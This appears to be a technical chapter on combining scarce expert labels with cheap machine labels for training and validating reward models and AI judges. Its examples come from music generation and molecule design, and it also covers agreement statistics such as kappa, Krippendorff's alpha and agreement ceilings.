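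## Combining a few expert labels with many machine labels

Machine labels are cheap but repeat the machine's mistakes, while more reliable expert labels are scarce, so many developers use both. How well this works depends mostly on whether the machine's mistakes are scattered, so that they partly cancel out, or consistent.

### Machine labels first, expert labels second

The simplest combination is to train a reward model on a large set of pseudo-labels and then continue training on a small set of human labels. *CMI-RewardBench* tests this on music. The researchers gathered clips from 23 music generators and used Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that accepts audio, to compare 129,545 pairs on musicality and on match to the request. They ran every comparison twice, reversing the order of the clips the second time. The order affected the musicality verdicts, with the same set of clips winning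 52% of comparisons when they came first and 59% when they came second. The researchers discarded pairs with inconsistent verdicts, which left about 110,000.

For the human labels, 31 expert annotators compared 4,027 pairs on the same two questions. The researchers set aside 500 pairs for testing and added ratings of single clips from an older dataset, MusicEval, for a total of 6,647 human-labelled training samples.

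Their reward model, CMI-RM, gives each clip one score for musicality and one for how well it matches the request. The researchers trained it first on the pseudo-labels with the usual logistic loss, then on the human labels for just 250 steps. They also trained versions on only one kind of label. The first two columns below show how often each version agreed with people's choices, and the last two show rank correlations with human ratings.

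| Training labels | CMI-RewardBench's own pairs | Music Arena votes | MusicEval ratings | PAM ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 71.1% | 64.3% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Human labels only | 72.2% | 71.3% | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Both | 76.1% | 73.4% | 0.83 | 0.55 |

A four-point gain on 500 pairs could be partly luck, but the combination did best on all four tests. The version without pseudo-labels did badly on MusicEval even though it had trained on other ratings from that dataset. This suggests that 6,647 samples were too few for a network with about 30 million adjustable parameters.

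The pseudo-labels helped even though the model that produced them judged musicality poorly. Qwen3-Omni matched people's musicality choices only 60.4% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 65.8%. CMI-RM reached 70.8% after training on Qwen3-Omni's labels alone, and 78.2% after further training on human labels. A model can become more accurate than the one that labeled its training data if the labeling mistakes follow no pattern it can learn. Qwen3-Omni gave the same musicality verdict 94.4% of the time when asked again, so it mostly repeated its mistakes on a given pair, but those mistakes could still be scattered across different kinds of music. CMI-RM also started from an encoder built for music, which probably helped.

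Training on human labels reduced CMI-RM's agreement with its teacher, Qwen3-Omni, from 80.6% to 63.7% on musicality and from 79.2% to 68.4% on how well the music matched the request.

When annotators judged the 500 test pairs again, they agreed with the original labels about 75% of the time. CMI-RM's 78.2% is higher, but this doesn't show that it judges better than people, because both sets of human labels contain mistakes. If every pair were equally hard, 75% agreement would mean that even a perfect model could match the original labels only about 85% of the time.

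### How pseudo-labels fail

Pseudo-labels can make a reward model too confident. If a label gives A a 100% chance of beating B, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, even on pairs where the teacher was wrong. *CMI-RewardBench* softens the labels to a 90% chance of A winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is then lowest at a gap of about 2.2.

Without softening, the pseudo-labels barely improved musicality accuracy. After training on human labels, the model reached 75.2%, compared with 75.0% for a model trained without pseudo-labels. With softening, it reached 77.8%, but the researchers also shortened the first stage of training, so softening may not account for the whole gain.

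More machine labels don't fix consistent mistakes. Qwen3-Omni preferred the same clip for musical quality and for fit to the request in 91% of pairs, compared with about 82% for the human annotators, so it distinguished less between the two. CMI-RM's two scores are also closely correlated. The benefit of extra pseudo-labels levelled off at around 64,000, and replacing some of them with labels from Gemini brought only small and uneven gains.

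### Training on human labels alone

*TuneJury*, by contrast, uses no pseudo-labels. The researchers pooled 17,554 training pairs from four public datasets, mostly the comparisons that Grötschla and colleagues had collected. One dataset contained ratings instead of comparisons, so the researchers paired songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point. The reward model is a small network on top of existing audio and text encoders, with 2.8 million adjustable parameters.

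It agreed with people on 70.9% of 2,035 held-out pairs. Agreement ranged from 67.4% on Grötschla and colleagues' pairs to 90.8% on the pairs made from ratings, which were easy because of how the researchers had chosen them.

TuneJury scored 71.9% on the Music Arena votes in CMI-RewardBench, between CMI-RM's scores with pseudo-labels (73.4%) and without them (71.3%). On the expert musicality comparisons, TuneJury scored 71.4% and CMI-RM scored 78.2%, but CMI-RM had trained on other pairs from the same collection. TuneJury's score rose to 76.8% with an encoder from the same family as CMI-RM's.

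The two studies suggest that pseudo-labels are most useful when human labels are few. Pseudo-labels clearly improved a model with 6,647 human samples. TuneJury came close to the same performance without them by using more human data, and a better encoder closed much of the remaining gap. But the two projects also used different human labels, so comparing them can't measure how much a pseudo-label helps. A more direct test would add pseudo-labels to TuneJury's training set, which its developers have left for later.

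Human labels also have gaps. In a test with four generators and a set of real recordings, TuneJury ranked the generators in the same order as human raters but put the recordings third, while the raters put them first. Few of its training pairs included real music. TuneJury also used labels that already existed in public datasets, which a chemistry team can seldom do.

### Score gaps and new generators

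Developers can use the gap between a reward model's scores for two items to decide whether to trust its choice, if larger gaps go with higher accuracy. TuneJury was right 46% of the time when its two scores differed by less than 0.13, which is no better than guessing. It was right about 65% of the time for gaps between 0.40 and 0.73, and 97% of the time for gaps above 2.64. As with MotionCritic, a developer could therefore send only the close pairs to people.

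That rule stops working when the music changes. TuneJury agreed with people on only 53.7% of Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, after its training data ended, and CMI-RM agreed on 56.1%. Even when TuneJury's gap was above 1.2, it was right only 62% of the time. One cause was that it consistently scored some new generators too high or too low.

*TuneJury* corrects this by giving each generator $s$ an offset $\beta_s$ and leaving the reward model unchanged:

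$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big((r_A - \beta_{s(A)}) - (r_B - \beta_{s(B)})\big)$$

The correction keeps one familiar generator's offset at zero to fix the scale and estimates the other offsets from a few new human votes. With 10 votes, it raised agreement to 57.0%. Retraining the model took 250 extra votes to reach the same level, which is the basis for the claim that the correction needs about 25 times less data. With about 100 votes, the gain was around five percentage points.

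These savings are useful, but 57% is still a poor result. The offsets also went out of date quickly. Offsets fitted to 30 votes from February and March lowered agreement on April's votes from 64.0% to 61.1%. The offsets cancel when two clips come from the same generator, so the correction can't help with best-of-N selection.

### Using TuneJury as a target

The researchers then used TuneJury's score to improve generators in three ways. The first was best-of-N selection, with up to 32 clips per request. The chosen clip's score rose with N, which is guaranteed when the pool only grows. An automatic measure of how well the clip matched its text also rose. Three measures of resemblance to recorded music gave conflicting results about whether the selected clips had become more like it.

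The second method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it builds a clip, to raise the clip's score. In the third, the generator produces 900 clips and then trains on the 90 with the highest scores. The table shows the effect of these two methods. A lower distance means the clips resemble a set of recordings more closely.

| Generator and method | TuneJury score | Distance from recordings | Text match |
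|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux, adjusted noise | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| Stable Audio Open Small, adjusted noise | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 |
| FluxAudio-S, trained gently | −0.26 → −0.10 | 1.76 → 2.05 | 0.092 → 0.111 |
| FluxAudio-S, trained hard | −0.26 → 0.15 | 1.76 → 2.43 | 0.092 → 0.116 |

TangoFlux started with the lowest score and improved on every measure. Stable Audio Open Small started higher, and its score rose while both other measures got worse, though the test covered only 30 requests. FluxAudio-S moved further from the recordings the harder it was trained. Repeating the gentle training for several rounds made its TuneJury score collapse.

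This conflict between measures doesn't show that TuneJury has captured a real preference, although the researchers see it as evidence of one. A scorer that simply favored heavy bass would also pull a generator away from ordinary recordings. The researchers collected no new human votes on the results, so we don't know whether listeners would prefer any of these clips.

### Choosing which items people see

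Expert labels help more when they replace machine labels that are wrong. Suppose a machine judge labels 10,000 pairs and gets 1,000 of them wrong. An expert who checks 1,000 random pairs will correct about 100 mistakes. If a developer can pick out 1,000 doubtful pairs, half of them wrong, the expert will correct 500 mistakes by checking the same number of pairs.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find doubtful pairs by training a reward model on the machine's labels and checking which of those labels it fails to reproduce:

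1. A language model labels every pair, following instructions from the user.
2. A reward model trains on these labels, then scores the same pairs.
3. The developer ranks the pairs by how far the reward model's scores support the label. A wide gap in favour of the labelled winner suggests that the label fits the general pattern. A small or negative gap is a warning.
4. The user checks a tiny sample from the top of the ranking, to make sure the language model has broadly understood the task.
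5. The software reverses the labels at the very bottom, and people label the pairs just above them.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trustworthy machine labels, and the cycle repeats.

Xu and colleagues matched the quality of full human labelling on a dataset of conversations and a dataset of summaries, using 6% to 7% of the human labels. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on all the human labels.

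The method depends on the language model getting the easy cases right and on its mistakes standing out from the pattern. If it always favors confident wording, the reward model will learn that preference and give those pairs wide gaps, so no person will ever review them. The small check in step 4 would catch a gross misunderstanding but could easily miss a moderate bias.

Step 5 is also risky where tastes differ. A label that contradicts the general pattern may be a mistake, or it may reflect what a minority of listeners like, in which case reversing it automatically would erase their preference from the data.

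Another warning sign is disagreement between models. He and colleagues used this to choose the cases that experts labelled in their codebook experiment. For each utterance, they measured how widely the labels from $n$ models were spread:

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$. With six models, $D$ is 0 if they all agree, about 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they all choose different labels. The researchers picked cases that covered as many different confusions between labels as possible, rather than simply taking those with the highest scores.

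The experts labelled and explained 120 cases in all, which took each of them about three hours. The rewritten codebook raised the accuracy of machine labelling from 53.4% to 64.9%. When the experts instead reviewed changes drafted by a language model, accuracy stayed between 52.0% and 53.7%. The experts seem to have shared much less of their knowledge when they reviewed a model's work than when they judged cases themselves.

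We can't tell how much the choice of cases contributed, because no experts labelled 120 random cases for comparison. The models did disagree more on harder cases, and disagreement between models from different companies was more informative than disagreement between versions of one model playing different experts. But if all the models make the same mistake, disagreement won't reveal it.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, try to predict directly how much a human label will help. They collected human and machine labels for about 10,000 pairs, trained reward models on many mixtures of the two, and fitted another model to predict which mixtures would work best. The mixtures selected this way worked better than either all-human or all-machine labels. Human labels helped most on requests of moderate complexity, so the hardest items aren't always the best use of a person's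 time. However, the predictor needs a large set of items that people have already labelled.

All these methods have trouble when people disagree. A narrow gap between two songs may mean that listeners are split, and one more listener's label won't resolve the split. In such cases, a developer should ask several people, or the person who will use the result.

### Active learning with chemists

Active learning means asking experts about the items that should improve a model most. In chemistry, it has to work while a generator keeps producing new molecules, some of which get high scores because of errors in the predictor.

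In *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022) had a system learn its scoring function from a chemist's responses to generated molecules. In simulations, the system improved markedly with fewer than 200 responses. The researchers also tried it with a medicinal chemist.

*Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024) uses chemists to correct an existing predictor. In the main example, the predictor estimates whether a molecule will act on DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain. It is a random forest, a collection of 200 simple decision trees that vote, trained on only 240 molecules. A generator optimises the predicted score for a while, then pauses. The software selects ten of the generator's high-scoring molecules for an expert to assess, retrains the predictor on the answers, and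 repeats this five times before the generator resumes.

Nahal and colleagues compared four ways to pick the molecules. The software could take those with the highest scores, those the trees disagreed about most, or a random selection. Or it could use a measure called expected predictive information gain (EPIG):

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y, y_* \mid x, x_*)\,\big\|\,p(y \mid x)\,p(y_* \mid x_*)\big)\Big]$$

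Here $x$ is a molecule the expert might judge, $x_*$ is one of the generator's most promising molecules, and $y$ and $y_*$ are the unknown answers for each. The divergence is zero if learning $y$ would give no information about $y_*$. It is large if the trees that predict $x$ is active also tend to predict $x_*$ is active, because the expert's label for $x$ then helps show which trees' predictions for $x_*$ to trust.

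The expert answers with a slider from 0 to 100%. An answer of 40% becomes the label "inactive" ($h = 0$) with a confidence $u$ of 0.6. The predictor then retrains on the original data and the new answers together:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i=1}^{N_0} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\,\ell\big(f(x_t), h_t\big)$$

The first sum covers the $N_0$ original molecules and the second covers the $T$ molecules that the expert judged. Confident answers get more weight. But the slider starts at 50%, and chemists could leave it there if they had no opinion. Such an answer still counts as a label with half the maximum weight, so it would be safer to exclude it.

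To test the system many times, the researchers simulated experts by adding random noise to the scores of an "oracle", a computer model whose scores they treated as correct. The table shows the predictor's average error on the final molecules with a noisy expert. Penalised logP is logP, a measure of fat solubility, with deductions for molecules that are hard to make.

| Molecules chosen by | Penalised logP | DRD2 alone | DRD2 with two other goals |
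|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2.15 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Highest score | 1.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 1.29 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| EPIG | 1.35 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Random choice | 1.91 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Feedback helped in every case. Choosing molecules carefully made a clear difference for logP, but for DRD2 a random choice among the high-scoring molecules did about as well as the best alternative. The simulations also make the method look better than it should in one respect, because random noise averages out, while chemists' shared dislike of unfamiliar structures would not.

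Three real chemists, all co-authors of the paper, then judged 50 molecules in each of three rounds. Without feedback, the top 500 molecules had an average score of 0.93 from the predictor and 0.50 from the oracle. After the third chemist's feedback, the predictor's average was 0.84 and the oracle's was 0.74, so the molecules had improved and the predictor overestimated them less. After the second chemist's feedback, the averages were 0.81 and 0.49. The predictor's error had shrunk because its scores were lower, but the molecules were no better. The first chemist's results fell in between, with an oracle score of 0.55.

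The wording of the question may explain much of this. The first two chemists read "How much would you prioritize this molecule as a DRD2 binder?" and judged whether the molecule would make a good starting point for a drug. The researchers then asked instead how strongly the chemist agreed with the prediction. The third chemist, who saw the new wording, also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, so we can't separate the two effects. Nobody tested any of the molecules in a laboratory.

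Feedback on one property can also make another worse. The third chemist's molecules' score for avoiding hERG, a channel in the heart that drugs should not block, fell from 0.91 to 0.82.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Sometimes a developer doesn't need better labels for training, only a trustworthy average, such as how often people prefer a new generator to the old one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. An AI judge labels a large set of items, people label a small random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) added an adjustable weight $\lambda$ in *PPI++*:

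$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

$\bar{Y}_n$ is the average human label on the $n$ sampled items, $\bar{f}_n$ is the judge's average label on those items, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the judge's average label on the other $N$ items.

Suppose people prefer the new generator in 60% of 200 sampled pairs, while the judge prefers it in 68% of those pairs and in 70% of 20,000 others. The judge overstates the new generator's win rate by eight points on the sample, but its higher rate on the other pairs suggests that the sample was slightly unfavourable to the new generator. The estimate is $60 + \lambda(70 - 68)$, which gives 62% when $\lambda = 1$, 61% when $\lambda = 0.5$, and 60%, with no influence from the judge, when $\lambda = 0$.

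The method doesn't need an accurate judge to be unbiased, but the savings depend on accuracy. With very many machine labels and the best weight, $n$ human labels are worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and machine labels. If each answer is equally common for both people and the judge, and they agree on a share $a$ of items, then $\rho = 2a - 1$. For 200 human labels:

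| Agreement | Best weight | Worth with best weight | Worth with full weight ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 556 | 500 |

If the judge agrees with human labels 75% of the time, the margin of error falls only from about ±7 percentage points to ±6. At 90% agreement, it falls to about ±4. At 60%, trusting the judge fully is worse than ignoring it. Fewer machine labels also reduce the benefit. With 2,000 machine labels and 90% agreement, 200 human labels give about the same precision as 478 human labels alone.

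Music judges therefore look much less useful for measurement than for training. By the same formula, Qwen3-Omni's 60.4% agreement on musicality would make 200 human labels as useful as about 209, and Gemini 3 Pro's 65.8% would make them as useful as about 222. With CMI-RM's 78.2%, they would be as useful as about 293.

The items that people label have to be a random sample. If a developer sends people only the doubtful items, the judge's errors on those items will look worse than its errors overall, and the correction will overshoot. A developer who wants people to label more of the doubtful items and still measure the judge's overall errors can give every item a known, nonzero chance of going to a person, then weight each human label by the inverse of that chance. Keeping a separate random sample for measurement is simpler. The judge must not have trained on that sample, or it will look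 more accurate than it is.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In that case, adding machine labels to 200 human labels can be worth at most as much as having 400 human labels. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller.

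The figure of 556 is consistent with this because it assumes balanced labels, which here would mean that the evaluated model is right half the time, so a judge with 90% accuracy is far better than the model. If the model is instead right 90% of the time and the judge still agrees with people on 90% of answers, the correlation drops from 0.8 to about 0.44, and 200 human labels are worth only about 249. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are split evenly between passing wrong answers and failing right ones. A team that grades its newest coding model with a judge of similar ability should therefore expect to need most of the human labels it would have needed without the judge.

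## Measuring whether a scorer agrees with people

How many human labels a machine scorer can replace depends on how closely it agrees with people. Researchers measure that agreement in several ways, and the same scorer can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four measures of agreement

Accuracy on held-out pairs is the most direct measure. Researchers set some preference pairs aside before training, then count how often the scorer gives the higher score to the output people preferred. This measure suits a scorer that will label new pairs. But accuracy depends heavily on which pairs they set aside, because almost any scorer ranks a good output above a terrible one.

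If people gave ratings instead of choosing, researchers usually report a rank correlation. One of these, Kendall's tau, comes from checking every possible pair of items:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that the scorer and the people put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1.

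Correlation does not measure how harshly a judge rates. A judge that rates every output two points lower than people do can still correlate perfectly with them. This does not matter when the judge is used to pick the better of two outputs, but it does when the judge is used to reject every output rated below 3. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings. Only 27 of those also passed a stricter test, which corrected for chance and compared each judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other.

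That correction matters when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose maintainers accept 90% of code changes. A judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time without having read any code. Cohen's kappa removes this free agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each party gave its usual mix of answers at random. For the judge that accepts everything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. With preference pairs shown in random order, $p_e$ is about 0.5, so 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.2 and 80% gives 0.6.

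Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, allows for missing labels, and can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from anywhere in the dataset. In *MotionInsight*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three annotators rate the movement of one object or person in each of 6,879 videos, and reported an alpha of 0.74. Alpha is this high partly because the dataset mixes real footage with clips from weak generators, which makes $D_e$ large. The same annotators would probably have a lower alpha on clips from a single generator.

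The fourth measure applies to whole systems. Researchers average the scores for each generator, rank the generators, and check whether people would rank them in the same order.

### Good rankings from poor judgements

A scorer can rank systems perfectly and still be useless for judging single items. For example, a scorer could identify which generator made a video and give the video that generator's average human rating. It would put the generators in the right order, but it would give all videos from the same generator the same score, so it couldn't rank them.

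This scorer would also correlate well with people's ratings. Zhan and colleagues published the average and spread of people's physical plausibility ratings for nine generators and for real footage. If each source supplied the same number of videos, a scorer that used only the source would have a correlation of about 0.92 with those ratings. Without the real footage, the correlation would still be about 0.80.

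Rankings also hide random mistakes. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B in 70% of pairs, and a scorer agrees with people on only 60% of pairs, with its mistakes made at random. It will score A higher in 54% of pairs ($0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4$). Over 1,000 pairs, it will rank A above B 99% of the time.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found this pattern when five AI judges compared nine systems on 4,000 pairs. The judges' median kappa with human votes was 0.22, yet two judges each had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, reversing only two of the 36 pairs of systems. Another judge had a tau of 0.17, reversing 15. Every judge's result was consistent with random mistakes, but according to the study, nine systems are too few to distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones.

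In an extreme case from search engine research, *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) included a baseline that assumed documents were irrelevant. The baseline's alpha was −0.34, worse than chance, but on some measures its ranking of search systems still correlated at 0.70 with the ranking from human labels.

A scorer can also agree with people on most pairs and still pick the wrong system. Suppose people prefer system A's output to system B's in 55% of pairs, and a scorer matches them on 90% of pairs but makes all its mistakes in favour of B. It will prefer A in only 45% of pairs. Small gaps between strong systems are therefore hard to detect, and *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) calls it an open question whether AI judges can do so reliably.

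A developer choosing between two generators needs a scorer that ranks them correctly, and MoBERT would have done that. It would have failed for best-of-N selection and preference training, which need accurate scores for individual outputs.

### The agreement ceiling

No scorer can match every label if people label the same pair differently. The highest agreement a scorer could reach depends on how these disagreements are spread across the pairs.

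Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular output in a pair. Two people agree if both choose it or both reject it, which has probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A scorer that always knows the more popular output matches a randomly chosen person with probability $q$. Both formulas become simpler if we write $d = 2q - 1$ for the majority's lead, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees:

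$$\text{agreement between two people} = \frac{1 + d^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{best scorer's accuracy} = \frac{1 + d}{2}$$

Now take the average over all pairs. If two people agree a share $a$ of the time, the average of $d^2$ must be $2a - 1$. The best scorer's accuracy depends on the average of $d$, which the agreement rate doesn't fix but does limit. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of $d^2$ and at most the square root of that average. This gives

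$$a \;\le\; \text{agreement ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If two people agree on 60% of pairs, the ceiling on a scorer's agreement with a person is between 60% and about 72%. It is 60% if people are unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, because the best scorer is then always right on that fifth and right half the time on the others ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$). It is about 72% if every pair is equally contested, with 72% of people on one side and 28% on the other.

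| Two people agree | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

A third label for each pair doesn't help locate the ceiling, because with 60% agreement, three people are unanimous on 40% of pairs at both extremes. Ten labels per pair do help, because all ten people agree on about 20% of pairs at the lower extreme and 4% at the upper extreme. A developer would need ten labels per pair only for a small sample of pairs.

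The derivation assumes that all the labels come from one population and that the scorer has no information about who gave them. A personalised scorer can exceed this ceiling if people disagree because their tastes differ. The ceiling also applies only to single labels. A scorer compared with the majority view of a large group could in principle be right on every pair that isn't tied.

### "As accurate as a human"

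Cideron and colleagues trained a music reward model that matched 60% of users' choices, and their own team also matched 60%. The team's figure is based on 156 pairs and has a margin of error of about eight points, so the ceiling from the formula could be anywhere from 52% to 80%. The ceiling can't be much below 60%, because the reward model matched that share of choices on 15,000 pairs.

If the ceiling is 60%, the reward model has learned everything it can about shared taste. If it is 80%, the model has covered a third of the distance from guessing to the best possible score. The comparison with the team can't show which figure is closer to the true ceiling. It also compares staff with users, and two users might have agreed with each other more often.

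Even a firm 60% would mean less than it seems to. Suppose every pair of songs splits listeners 72 to 28. A typical listener then picks the less popular song 28% of the time, and so does a scorer that is "as accurate as a human". That scorer is still a poor substitute for a panel, because many individual choices cancel out when ten listeners vote, while a fixed scorer gives the same answer every time it is run.

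A scorer can also appear to beat people if researchers compare its agreement with a majority vote to the agreement between two individuals. In the same example, two listeners agree 60% of the time, while one listener agrees with the majority 72% of the time. A scorer that agrees with the majority on 65% of pairs exceeds the 60% figure but is still worse than an ordinary listener at matching the majority. A fair comparison tests the scorer and the person against the same target.

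### When several answers are acceptable

People sometimes find more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can occur within a single rater, who might accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" for a comment, depending on how they read the instructions.

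Forcing people to choose hides the pairs where they have no preference, and can favour the wrong judge. Suppose people clearly prefer one song in 60 out of 100 pairs and like both songs equally in the other 40. If forced to choose in those 40, they pick the shorter song. Judge X matches all 60 clear preferences but picks the longer song in the other 40 pairs, so it agrees with people on 60 pairs. Judge Y gets 15 of the clear preferences wrong but picks the shorter song in the other 40, so it agrees on 85. A standard test would rank Y higher, although all of Y's mistakes are on pairs where people have a clear preference.

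The alternative that Guerdan and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Ask each rater to mark every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set".
2. For each item, calculate the share of raters who included each answer.
3. Obtain the same shares from each AI judge.
4. Prefer the judge whose shares are closest to the human ones, measured by the average squared difference.
5. Let whoever uses the judge decide what to do with items that have several acceptable answers. A moderator might remove any comment that at least half the raters would accept calling toxic.

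Across 11 rating tasks and nine AI models, judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. For toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but second to last by forced choice.

That result partly depends on an assumption. The toxicity dataset contains only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In an earlier version of the analysis, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the better judge at an assumed share of 20% or less, and Mistral Small was better at 30% or more.

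They also prove that response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the question offered an option for every combination of answers. For a preference pair, this only requires adding "either is fine" and telling raters when to use it. In their simulations, one rating per item with complete options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without them.

### Testing whether an AI judge can replace a rater

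None of these measures has an obvious pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether an AI judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its members does:

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. Leave one person out. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the remaining people's labels, and how well the AI judge's label does.
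3. Calculate how often the AI judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the AI judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the AI judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the money saved, and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat this with each person left out, and correct for the number of tests. The AI judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

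Suppose an AI judge and a chemist each label 100 pairs of molecules. The AI judge's label is closer to the other chemists' labels on 15 pairs, the chemist's is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the AI judge scores 80% and the chemist 85%. The AI judge is five points behind, but the test allows 20, and the 15-point margin is large enough for the AI judge to win. An AI judge can therefore pass by being good enough for its price, even if it is not as good as the person.

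Calderon and colleagues tried six AI models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with the right prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared two outputs, which is the task closest to preference labelling. The human experts agreed on just 66% of the MT-Bench items.

Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under the test always gives the majority's answer, so a judge can pass while ignoring what a consistent minority wants. They suggest a modified version of the test for subjective tasks.

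The test also needs the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when thousands of users vote. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the AI judge passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10%. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.5, the mixed panel's must be reliably above 0.45.

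The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The AI judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement, measured by alpha, is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little shared judgement to preserve. Agreement of 60% on preference pairs gives an alpha of about 0.2, so music preferences like those in MusicRL are at the limit. Neither test would work on MusicRL's own data, because each pair has only one user's label.

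### How validation misleads

The easiest mistake is to train a generator on a scorer and then use the same scorer to show that the generator improved. When Cideron and colleagues trained a music model on their sound-quality scorer, the average rating the scorer predicted for the model's music rose from 3.5 to 4.6 out of 5. This shows that the training worked, but training on a bad scorer would raise that scorer's ratings too. The text-match score, which they hadn't trained on, rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.61. That is weak but independent evidence, and their listening tests were much stronger. MoDiPO's gain in FID may be partly circular in the same way.

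Leaving out ties or difficult pairs also inflates results. Raters preferred Cideron and colleagues' MusicRL-R to the original model in 65% of comparisons, preferred the original in 13%, and rated the two equal in 22%. The published win rate of 83% leaves out the ties, and counting each tie as half a win gives 76%. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who sees only the 83% might expect about four in five listeners to notice an improvement.

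A scorer's measured agreement with people can depend heavily on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. The crowd workers' average ratings were reliable, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted those averages no better than the AI judge's scores did, so the two groups apparently applied different standards. A music scorer that agrees with professional musicians might likewise fail to predict what the public enjoys.

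Raters may also defer to a machine's answer if they see it first. In their molecule study, Nahal and colleagues asked the third chemist how strongly they agreed with the computer's prediction. A chemist with no firm view could easily go along with it, and the label would then look like independent support. The study wasn't designed to measure how much the prediction swayed the answers, so we don't know whether this happened.

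Finally, a scorer may have been tested on different generators from those it will be used on. Cideron and colleagues collected their users' preferences on a different version of MusicLM from the one they later trained. CMI-RM's agreement with Music Arena votes fell from 73% to 56% on newer generators. To prepare for this problem, Zhan and colleagues used clips from four commercial video generators only in their test set. Their results should therefore better predict performance on a new generator, at least if that generator fails in similar ways.

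### Two recent checks in science

In *Matter to Mechanism*, Sourav, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,645 papers on batteries and other materials. An AI system receives a problem, such as a cathode that loses capacity, proposes a solution, and explains why it should work. The proposal's overall score is a weighted average of six automatic measures.

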